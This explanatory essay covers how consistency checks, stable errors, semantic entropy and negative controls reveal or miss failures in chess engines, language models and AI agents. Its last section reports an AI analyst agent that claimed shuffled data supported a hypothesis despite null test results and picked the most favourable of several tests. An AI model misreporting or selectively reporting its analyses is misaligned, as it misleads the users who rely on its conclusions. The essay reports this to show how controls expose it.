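The chess experiments by Fluri and colleagues show most fully what violations can reveal. Few people can judge whether the chess engine Leela has evaluated a position correctly, but even an amateur can see that rotating a board without pawns should not change who is winning. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers had it search 400 positions, or nodes, per evaluation, which is enough for it to play above human level.

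They generated 200,000 boards without pawns or castling, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in score. For the other checks, they used 400,000 positions from master-level games. In one of these checks, called position mirroring, they swapped the two sides' positions. The table gives the share of positions where the difference exceeded each threshold.

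| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections, no pawns | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| After the recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| After a forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

The pawnless boards look worst partly because each had seven chances to fail. They are also rare in master games. Mirroring, which can be applied to ordinary positions, almost never changed the score by much. Still, 0.6% of 200,000 boards is about 1,200. When two scores that should match differ by more than 0.25, at least one of them must be off by more than 0.125.

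In Fluri and colleagues' examples of failures, rotating or mirroring a position changed the player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced violations after recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and differences above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

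Martin and colleagues examined why Stockfish gives different scores to equivalent positions. Transforming a board changes the order in which the program considers moves, which in a short search affects the lines it explores. When the search looked ten single moves ahead, forcing the same order eliminated about 95% of the differences on random positions and about two-thirds on positions from real games. At 20 single moves ahead, differences on real positions were much rarer. In a sample of 200 such positions, the differences always stopped once the search was deep enough. Martin and colleagues conclude that the differences are "a feature, not a bug", because fixing them would slow the engine without improving its play.

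In a position from one of Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead, and after the players' positions were swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. The two scores should have been equal, so at least one was off by 0.75 pawns or more. But a wrong score doesn't necessarily mean that a programmer made a mistake, because an engine that stops searching early can only estimate. Experts need to know that the score may be wrong when they decide whether to rely on it, but a developer deciding whether to change the program also needs to know whether a change would improve anything.

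### Random and adversarial search

Testing randomly chosen inputs estimates how often a system fails on inputs of that kind, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. So Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which started with 1,000 random boards and favoured those whose score changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It exchanged pieces between these boards, made small random changes and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again.

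With a search of 1,600 nodes and 50,000 boards for each method, the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. In the first run, 0.09% of its boards had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of the random boards. But it found fewer small failures, with 8.9% of its boards above 0.05, compared with 15.0% of the random ones.

The random sample of 50,000 boards contained no difference above 1, which by a standard rule of thumb suggests that such failures occur on fewer than about 3 in 50,000 random boards. A rerun of the genetic search still found one. Both results can be right, because a failure can be very rare among random boards and still be easy to find with a deliberate search. For the same reason, the genetic algorithm's 0.09% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

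Access to the inside of a model can make the search more efficient. The same study tested a model that read the facts of a legal case and predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model had been close to undecided. But paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its predictions that there was no violation.

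The study also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model first denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the record worse. If a worse record can never count in a suspect's favour, at least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong, but the test does not show whether the suspect should have received bail.

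### Language models since 2023

The forecasting results in the study by Fluri and colleagues are now dated. The probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its negation should have summed to one, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of tests, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 still had a "strong" violation in 58.8% of the Bayes' rule tests, but the threshold there was much stricter. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation before comparing it with 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 was enough.

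Later tests give mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two consistency measures, which compare a model's probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. Yuan and colleagues put related questions to GPT-5.1 separately and found large gaps. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, but the squared difference from one averaged 0.047, a root-mean-square gap of about 22 percentage points. Keeping probabilities consistent may be easier when the outcomes appear together.

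The newest models do well on simple rules. Potash found that probabilities that should sum to one nearly always did. On the harder task of inferring an unstated fact and reasoning from it, the direct and calculated answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The less consistent models had most of their trouble with claims that combined several linked facts. A model can also follow one rule and often break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher probability than either one alone, but reversed the expected order in 29.2% of tests where a probability should have moved steadily in one direction as some quantity increased.

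The language models that Hu and colleagues tested in late 2025 were much less consistent than Leela at chess. Five of the six ran without extended reasoning. No model scored a pawnless position and its 180-degree rotation within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. The error messages help explain the failures. The models declined to score 1,367 of the rotated positions, and in 818 of those cases they claimed that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king on each side, so the models had misread the board in those cases.

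### Whether an inconsistent system can be trusted

A single violation does show, as Fluri and colleagues write, that a model "cannot be trusted for absolute correctness", but few people expect a chess engine or a forecaster to be always right. Fluri and colleagues make a stronger claim about GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, that such failures "render any forecasts by these models inherently untrustworthy". Leela is a counterexample to the general principle behind this claim, because it breaks the rules of consistency and still plays better than any human.

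An engine can fail consistency checks and still play well, partly because large violations are rare. It also only has to choose a good move, and overrating every available move by the same amount doesn't change its choice. Engines of similar strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the search of two versions of Stockfish until each was about as strong as Leela. On the recommended-move check, 5.1% of the differences exceeded 0.25 for the version with a neural network, compared with 1.6% for the version with a hand-written evaluation function.

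But frequent, large violations can show that a model forecasts poorly on average. GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to one, but they missed by an average of 0.34. By the same inequality as before, its forecasts on those questions must have been off by at least 17 percentage points on average. For GPT-4, the average gap was 0.10, so the minimum average error was five points. These minimums cover the negated questions too, so a model that only misread the word "not" might do better on ordinary ones. The strong claim is therefore reasonable for GPT-3.5-turbo on these questions, but a minimum average error of five points would not make every GPT-4 forecast useless.

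Defenders of the stronger claim can reply that an average is the wrong standard where one decision can do great harm. Leela's score changed by more than 0.5 after 0.03% of its recommended moves. At 40 moves a game, that is about one such position every 80 games, and the opponent may not be able to exploit it. The same rate in 100,000 medical decisions would produce 30 gross inconsistencies, and the system's excellent average would not help a patient harmed by one of them. The risk is greater if somebody can choose the inputs. Hu and colleagues point to programs that were trained to play against KataGo, a Go engine stronger than any human, and beat it by leading it into serious blunders.

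This reply is a good reason to demand more than a high average for such uses, but it does not show that the system is worse than the alternative, which is often a person who also judges inconsistently. The violation rate is not enough to compare them, because it leaves out every error that satisfies the rule.

If single decisions carry high stakes, an expert should run the check on every case, not only when she first evaluates the system. If a case fails, she has a reason to withhold that output, even if she keeps using the system for other cases. Potash's results support treating failed cases differently from the rest. For all seven models, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large where the two routes disagreed widely as where they nearly agreed.

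## Answers that are consistent and wrong

A consistency check looks for clashes between outputs, so it cannot catch a stable error, which is a wrong answer that a system repeats when somebody rewords the question or asks it again. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of a medical question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and whose doctors are testing for Lyme disease. The options include amoxicillin and tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. The language model Llama3-8B changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options, so a consistency check would have caught the problem. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline.

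Some stable errors come from the training data. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, a model trained on them may repeat it too, however the question is worded.

Other consistent wrong answers come from a shortcut that works equally well on every rewording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of each question. Six of the models had almost identical scores. All six got 25% on one benchmark, 27% on another and 23% on a third. Six different models are unlikely to know equally much about everything. The most likely explanation, though Lunardi and colleagues do not give it, is that all six picked the same option number every time (or that the scoring program read their output that way). Their scores would then be the share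 of questions with the right answer in that position. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so a model that always picks the first one passes the paraphrase check on every question.

A model may also lack a fact and fill the gap with the same guess each time. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. A model told to work through English answered the University of Buenos Aires, but he took it at the National University of La Plata. Diskind and colleagues think the model fell back on a likely answer for an Argentine lawyer. Rewording the question would probably not change such a guess, because the same university would still be the most likely answer.

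### What agreement between two answers is worth

Suppose a system answers each question correctly with probability $p = 0.7$, and an expert asks it the same question twice. If the two answers are independent, both are right with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and both are wrong with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two wrong answers agree only if they are wrong in the same way. If there are $k$ equally likely wrong answers, this happens in one case out of $k$, so

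$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/k}.$$

With nine wrong alternatives, agreement between the two answers raises the chance that they are right from 70% to $0.49/0.50$, or 98%. With only one wrong alternative, as in a yes-or-no question, the chance rises to $0.49/0.58$, or 84%. But if the system repeats its first answer to each question, the two answers always agree and the chance stays at 70%.

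The expert can't tell from the system's accuracy which of these cases she is in. What matters is how much the chance of a right answer varies from question to question. If that chance averages 0.7 and has variance $v$, the average of its square is $0.49 + v$. With one wrong alternative, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.49 + v}{0.58 + 2v}.$$

When every question is equally hard, $v = 0$ and the result is 84%. When the system always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, $v$ reaches its maximum of 0.21 and the result is 70%.

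Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a system might always answer 60% of questions correctly, always give the same wrong answer to 10%, and guess on the remaining 30%. If a third of its guesses are right, it is also right 70% of the time overall. Suppose its wrong guesses are scattered over nine alternatives. When two of its answers to a question agree, the chance that they are right rises to 85%, and when ten agree, it rises only to 86%. Asking a hundred times would add practically nothing, because repetition filters out the guesses but not the stable errors. The chance of being right can't exceed the share of stable answers that are right, which here is 60 out of 70.

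### Stable errors in published tests

Mehta's AI agents were right more often on questions where their ten runs took few different sequences of actions. But on 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent used at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong. Taking the most common of three answers, a standard way to improve accuracy, therefore added at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes these consistent errors to an early mistake that commits the agent to a wrong line of inquiry and that its other runs tend to repeat.

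A scoring problem made the usual pattern seem to reverse on the 36 hardest questions. Three of the four models scored 4 to 6 points lower on the questions they answered consistently than on those they answered inconsistently. The scoring program marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong, for example, because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". A model that gives such an answer on every run scores zero on every run, so the question looks hard and the model looks consistently wrong. When Mehta scored the answers by how many words they shared with the reference, all four models did better on the questions they answered consistently, by 9 to 16 points.

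Many of the stable errors were real, though. Models were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the original scoring marked 52 of those wrong. One annotator judged about 30% of the 52 to be acceptable answers, which leaves roughly 36 real errors, or 60% of the 61 cases. The share is high partly because Mehta called a question hard when the models averaged less than 40% on it. Still, an expert who asked one of these questions and saw the agent take the same route every time would more often than not have been looking at a wrong answer.

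The proportion of errors that are stable also depends on the subject. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks of factual questions, varying the prompts in ways that should not matter. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and each model's accuracy hardly changed between versions of the prompt. Yet Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the two models equally consistent.

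On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the same two models changed their answers much less often, on only 22% and 17% of the questions. Most errors across the models tested were stable, which fits the idea that models pick up widespread myths from their training data. But Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, whereas on TruthfulQA they shuffled the worked examples before the question. Shuffling examples may affect answers less, so some of the difference between the benchmarks could come from the checks themselves.

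If rewording a question doesn't disturb the model enough, a tester can try a stronger change. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question. Before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they added that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They collected 30 answers with these additions and 30 without, and measured how far the two sets differed. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than paraphrasing on all six of their benchmarks. On arithmetic word problems, a right answer outranked a wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 84% for paraphrases. On high-school statistics, however, the figure rose only from 55% to 60%, where 50% is chance.

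Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that the models answered with low accuracy but high consistency, and they suggest that certain statistical concepts trigger misconceptions that many models share. The evidence is indirect. They judge accuracy and consistency relative to the median question, and their consistency score compares the overall distribution of answers with and without the added sentence. A model that split its answers evenly between the same two options in both conditions would therefore count as perfectly consistent, even though it would fail an ordinary repetition check.

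Their results also show why an expert shouldn't read the rate of agreement as the probability that an answer is right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most of the models got wrong, a right answer had more agreement among repeated samples than a wrong one 79% of the time. Agreement therefore ranked answers fairly well, but it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. An answer that nine samples in ten agree on is more likely to be right than one with less agreement, but it may still be more likely to be wrong than right.

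### Consistent models and correct answers

Researchers often compare models to see whether consistency and accuracy go together, and the results are mixed. Lunardi and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on each benchmark against the share of questions on which it gave the same answer to every wording. The correlation was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. The smaller group includes all six models that seem to have always picked the same option. Their consistency was near perfect but their accuracy was about 24%, so they probably account for much of the negative correlation.

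*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports an unfavourable relation between consistency and medical mistakes among ten much stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked each model to produce something with a stated property, and then asked it whether its output had that property. For instance, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then have to answer the new question. The researchers scored consistency from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

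The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. They estimated that a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. However, ten models are a small sample, and the association became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests, which checks whether a model will approve an answer with incomplete reasoning. They also acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, since a model that approves everything will also approve its own answers, right or wrong.

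When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical concepts within the same model, the association between consistency and error nearly disappeared, with the coefficient falling from 1.12 to 0.15 (standard error 0.33). This result does not rule out a moderate association in either direction, but the study provides no evidence that a model made more or fewer errors on the concepts it applied most consistently.

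A comparison across models can't show whether consistency indicates which of a model's answers are right. Suppose Model A is right on 90% of questions and consistent on 90%, while Model B is right on 40% and consistent on 40%. The more consistent model is also more accurate, but if each model's right and wrong answers are equally likely to be consistent, a consistent answer from either model is no more likely to be right than an inconsistent one.

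| | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Model B | 160 | 240 | 240 | 360 |
| Both | 970 | 330 | 330 | 370 |

Model A is more consistent and more accurate than Model B. In the pooled data, 75% of the consistent answers are right, compared with 47% of the inconsistent ones. This gap arises entirely because consistent answers are more likely to have come from Model A. Model A's answers are right 90% of the time and Model B's 40% of the time, whether or not they are consistent. An expert who knows which of the two models she is using therefore can't use consistency to judge which of its answers are right.

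The same numbers work if the two rows are easy and hard questions for a single model. But in that case, as in Mehta's study, the gap can help an expert who doesn't know which questions are hard.

Diskind and colleagues tested whether a new way of prompting made a model's answers more consistent across 13 languages. The model worked through each question in every language and took the majority answer. The share of answer pairs that agreed across languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. But accuracy also rose, from 55% to 72%, and two right answers to the same question normally agree, so some of the added agreement may come from the higher accuracy.

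To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted the pairs into three groups: both answers right, one right, and both wrong. Write $P_0$ for the old method, $P_1$ for the new one, $C$ for agreement and $s$ for the group. If the new method changed only the accuracy, the expected rate of agreement would be

$$\sum_s P_0(C \mid s)\,P_1(s),$$

which takes the old rate of agreement in each group and applies it to the new mix of groups. The result was 68.1%. So about 18 of the 24 points by which consistency rose were what one would expect from the gain in accuracy, and six were left over.

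Diskind and colleagues count these six points as an improvement because predictable answers are useful in themselves, but an expert who wants to use agreement as a sign of truth should not. If a question has one right answer and the grading is accurate, two right answers always agree, and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one. The extra agreement can then come only from pairs in which both answers are wrong. So the new method made the model repeat the same mistake in more languages, as one would expect from a method that takes a majority vote over the same 13 languages whatever language the question came in. A language model did the grading, so some of the six points may be grading errors, but the same reasoning applies to any method that makes a system more consistent than its accuracy explains.

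Diskind and colleagues held correctness fixed and tested whether the method changed consistency. The expert wants to know whether right answers are consistent more often than wrong ones, so she needs to compare right and wrong answers from the same model on the same task, matched for difficulty as far as she can.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method for finding errors by repetition is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. A plain count of matching answers would treat "La Plata" and "He studied at La Plata" as a disagreement. Their method samples several answers to a question and uses a language model to group those with the same meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the entropy is

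$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Stiglitz ten times. If seven answers name La Plata and three name Buenos Aires, the entropy is 0.61, a sign that the model may be guessing. If all ten name the same city, the entropy is zero, whether that city is La Plata or Buenos Aires.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They set out to detect only confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as incorrect, which excludes errors a model makes consistently. Later writers have sometimes been less careful about the distinction. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" and calls an answer more trustworthy when the samples agree. That is true on average in the tests it cites, but semantic entropy would not flag a model that prescribed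 tetracycline to the pregnant patient on every run.

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether four uncertainty-based scores for detecting hallucinations respond to correctness or to consistency. They averaged each score over a model's right answers and over its wrong ones, and looked for a systematic difference across the 16 models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Four scores and three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each kind. At the 5% level, the scores distinguished consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 comparisons, but right from wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where models make many stable errors, none of the four scores distinguished right from wrong answers.

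They conclude that such techniques detect consistency, not correctness. This is a little too strong, since half of the comparisons for correctness showed a difference. The test also averages over whole benchmarks, so a score might separate individual answers better or worse than the results suggest. But the failure on TruthfulQA is what we would expect if the scores can detect correctness only when wrong answers are also unstable.

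Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem either. In Mehta's tests, the models' confidence ratings predicted failure about as well as chance, ranking a failed case as more likely to fail than a successful one 48% to 55% of the time. Agreement between runs ranked them correctly 65% to 74% of the time on the same questions. Wu and colleagues also found self-reported confidence near chance on all six of their benchmarks.

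### Stable errors in larger models

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies stable errors, which it calls "self-consistent errors". It reports that larger models make far fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but make stable errors about as often as smaller models do, or more often. All four types of detection method it tested did badly on stable errors.

If that pattern holds generally, agreement becomes less informative in one respect as systems improve. Suppose a small model gives unstable wrong answers to 20% of questions and stable wrong answers to 10%, while a larger model gives unstable wrong answers to only 5% and stable ones to the same 10%. The larger model makes half as many errors, but two-thirds of them pass a repetition check, up from one-third. By the ceiling formula from earlier, a pass can at most triple the odds that the small model's answer is right, but can multiply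 the odds for the larger model by at most 1.5.

Mehta's agents show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the check, by using at most two sequences of actions, on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for the weaker and less consistent Llama 3.1. But Llama also passed on a smaller share of the questions it got right, about a third compared with about four-fifths for Claude. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.3 for both models.

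So the ceiling can fall while the actual value of a pass stays the same or rises. Wu and colleagues found that their check separated right answers from wrong ones better in the larger Llama and Mistral models than in the smaller ones. A small model may be so erratic that even its right answers change when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. As right answers become more stable, instability becomes a clearer sign of error, even if a larger share of the remaining errors is stable. These studies used different checks and models, so an expert should not assume that either trend applies to the system she uses.

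### Changes that can dislodge a stable error

An error is stable only with respect to the changes that somebody has tried. A model that always picks the first option survives any number of paraphrases but gives itself away as soon as the tester shuffles the options. Changing the language can work in a similar way for facts. Diskind and colleagues sampled 13 answers in the language of the question, and for 24% of the questions not one of them was right. When the model instead worked through 13 different languages, the figure fell to 14%. For roughly one question in ten, then, the right answer turned up in another language although repeated sampling in the original one had missed it. (With 13 tries, some of the right answers will have been luck, but both methods had the same number.)

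Disagreement between languages does not show the tester which answer is right. The majority answer across the 13 languages was right for only 72% of questions, although at least one language gave the right answer for 86%. On questions about facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one language, Diskind and colleagues got slightly better results from a rule that allowed a minority answer to win than from a majority vote. Disagreement is still enough for a check, because it is a sign that the expert should look the fact up.

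When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia along with the questions, the models made fewer errors overall, and many of the errors that had been stable became unstable. The researchers traced the instability to the search step, which often found different passages for different wordings of the same question. This instability means that a paraphrase check could catch errors it would previously have missed, although the researchers present it as a drawback of retrieval, and it is one for a user who wants a steady answer. A smaller number of questions went from unstable answers to stable wrong ones.

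A second model can also help detect stable errors, because these errors often differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* describes a detector that also uses the internal activations of another model, and reports much better detection of stable errors in three model families. Models share errors as well, so how far to trust agreement between them is a separate question.

All these changes help only if the expert can find a version of the question, a document or a model that does not lead to the same mistake. If the mistake is about an obscure university degree, there is a fair chance that one exists. But a popular myth may appear in every language, in the retrieved pages and in the second model's training data, and then the answers will agree however the expert varies the test.

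## Checks that the answer changes when it should

LLaVA-Med-7B, an AI model for medical images, answers "Yes" whenever someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows a particular abnormality. If a tester swaps the X-ray for one from another patient with the same abnormality, the answer should stay the same, so the model always passes this invariance check. But Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) that it also answers "Yes" for an X-ray without the abnormality and for a photograph of a cat. It therefore scored 100% on 80 X-rays that all showed the abnormality it was asked about, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

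A system fails an invariance check only if its answer changes, so a system that never changes its answer passes every one. A negative control, in which a tester removes the information needed to reach the answer, can expose such a system because it will still give the same answer.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) traces negative controls to Francis Bacon, who four centuries ago proposed a "table of absence" for checking that a property does not appear where it should not. A negative control estimates how often a system reports a finding when there is nothing to find. Suppose an AI analyst reports a link between two variables in 90% of the datasets that contain one. If it also reports a link in 80% of the datasets that contain none, then by the odds formula its report multiplies the odds of a link by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If it reports a link in 5% of the datasets that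 contain none, the factor is 18.

The control has to cover the whole procedure, including any choice among results. If each analysis has a probability $\gamma$ of finding a link where none exists, and an analyst tries $m$ independent analyses and reports the best one, the probability of a false report is

$$1 - (1-\gamma)^m.$$

On data without a link, five independent analyses that each have a false positive rate of $\gamma = 5\%$ have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. A tester who reran only the final, chosen analysis on such data would measure 5% and miss the increase that comes from choosing among the five.

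### Why the two kinds of check belong together

A system that always answers "No", or always declines to answer, passes every negative control. It takes both kinds of check to expose systems that ignore their input. Lotfinia and colleagues combine two such tests in one number. Of the answers a model got right on the original X-rays, let $u$ be the share that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label (abnormality present or absent), and $o$ the share that change when it has the opposite label. Their measure is

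$$o - (1 - u) = o + u - 1.$$

A perfect model scores one. A model that always gives the same answer has $u = 1$ and $o = 0$, so it scores zero. A model that answers by tossing a coin also scores zero, because it has $u = o = 0.5$.

Mistral Small 4 did better than Gemma 4 on the invariance check, keeping 86% of its correct answers when the label stayed the same, compared with 78% for Gemma. But Mistral changed only 15% of its correct answers when the label was the opposite, while Gemma changed 54%. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed, so it scored only 0.01 on the combined measure, compared with about 0.31 for Gemma. The opposite-label swap takes more work than an ordinary sanity check because it requires labelled X-rays, but a hospital could run it once before adopting a model.

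The same pairing works outside medicine. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested whether Claude could tell from the weights of a small neural network what task the network had learned. Untrained networks were the negative control. For the invariance check, the researchers reordered the network's hidden units without changing its behaviour.

### An AI analyst on real and shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues applied both kinds of check to GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes and runs its own code. They gave it 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked it to analyse the data and answer on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

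To test invariance, the researchers made five changes that should not affect a competent analyst's conclusion. In three of them, they added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", or shuffled the names among the columns without changing the values or the written descriptions. In the other two, they told the agent that the answer was very probably "yes" or very probably "no". Shuffling the names is the most doubtful of the five, because an analyst has to notice that the names no longer fit before she can ignore them. The agent analysed each dataset 20 times under each change, giving 100 scores per dataset. As a negative control, the researchers repeated all 100 runs on data in which they had shuffled every column separately.

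The kind of change made little difference to the scores on the real data. It accounted for less than 6% of the variance in every dataset, and chance alone would account for about 4% with five groups of 20 scores. The rest came from differences between runs under the same change.

The first of the two tests, the Yes check, asks whether the average score on the real data is clearly above 50. A computer draws 10,000 new samples of 100 scores from the 100 observed ones, with replacement, and the dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the samples average 50 or less. The Overlap check compares the scores on real and shuffled data. If $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{shuffled}}$ are the two distributions of scores, smoothed into curves, the overlap is the area that lies under both:

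$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\bigl(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

An overlap of zero means that the agent never gave similar scores to real and shuffled data, and an overlap of one means that the two distributions were identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a threshold the researchers leave to the user. They interpret the four possible outcomes as follows:

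| | Passes the Overlap check | Fails the Overlap check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the Yes check | The "yes" is stable | The "yes" may not be based on the data |
| Fails the Yes check | There is some signal, but not enough for a "yes" | There is no evidence for a "yes" |

To test whether the checks respond to real relationships, the researchers created artificial outcomes in which the explanatory variables accounted for 0%, 1% or 10% of the variance. At 0%, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the scores generally rose and the overlap fell. The exceptions were two questions that asked about an effect in one direction, where the scores fell because the signal ran in the opposite direction. The overlap ignores direction, so a strong effect opposite to the one in the question could also produce a small overlap, which would make the label "some signal, but not enough" misleading.

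The results for the actual datasets were:

| Question (shortened) | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
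| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkey contests? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
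| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on social cues vary by culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The Overlap check can distinguish datasets that have similar average scores and both pass the Yes check. The mortgage and school datasets average 53.5 and 55.8 on real data, and both pass the Yes check. Only the mortgage data also pass the Overlap check, so Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent's "yes" is grounded in the data for mortgages but not for schools.

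This reading is a little too harsh on the school result. The averages for real and shuffled data are further apart for schools (38.5 points) than for mortgages (23.6 points). The overlap is larger for schools because the scores are more spread out, and most of it is at low scores. The shuffled school data had an average score of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 11.1. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can be far above its average, no more than about 12% of the smoothed curve can be above 50. At least 16 of the 28 percentage points of overlap must therefore be below 50. So the overlap arose mainly because the agent often answered "no" on the real data, and much less because it answered "yes" on the shuffled data. An expert should conclude that the agent could not settle the question, rather than that it saw patterns in noise.

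The mortgage result is also close to failing. With a standard deviation of 16.4 over 100 runs, the 95% interval for the average is about 50.2 to 56.7.

### What a single run would have shown

For each of the 11 datasets, at least one run on the real data gave a "yes", although six datasets failed at least one check. An expert who ran the agent once could therefore have received a polished report supporting any of the 11 claims.

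For eight datasets, five to ten runs on the real data reproduced the full 100-run result at least 95% of the time. On the school data, it took about 50 runs before even half of the smaller samples agreed with the full result, and on the mortgage data it took about 100. Agreement at 100 runs was guaranteed because the samples were compared with the result from all 100 runs, so the mortgage result might still change with more runs. Very small samples can also look far too convincing. If two or three runs all score above 50, every resample also averages above 50, and the Yes check gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

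Asking the agent how stable its conclusion is does not replace the extra runs. The researchers had a second instance of the same agent review each analysis and predict how many of 100 reasonable reanalyses would give a higher score. These predictions correlated with the actual share of higher-scoring runs at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. The predictions were therefore less informative on the shuffled data, where there was nothing to find and a user most needs a warning.

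Some runs on shuffled data also produced a confident "yes". In one, the agent found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had affairs. Its two tests showed no evidence of a difference, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but the agent wrote that the data supported the claim and gave the claim a score of 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. The control could expose this selective reporting because the researchers reran the entire analysis on the shuffled data.

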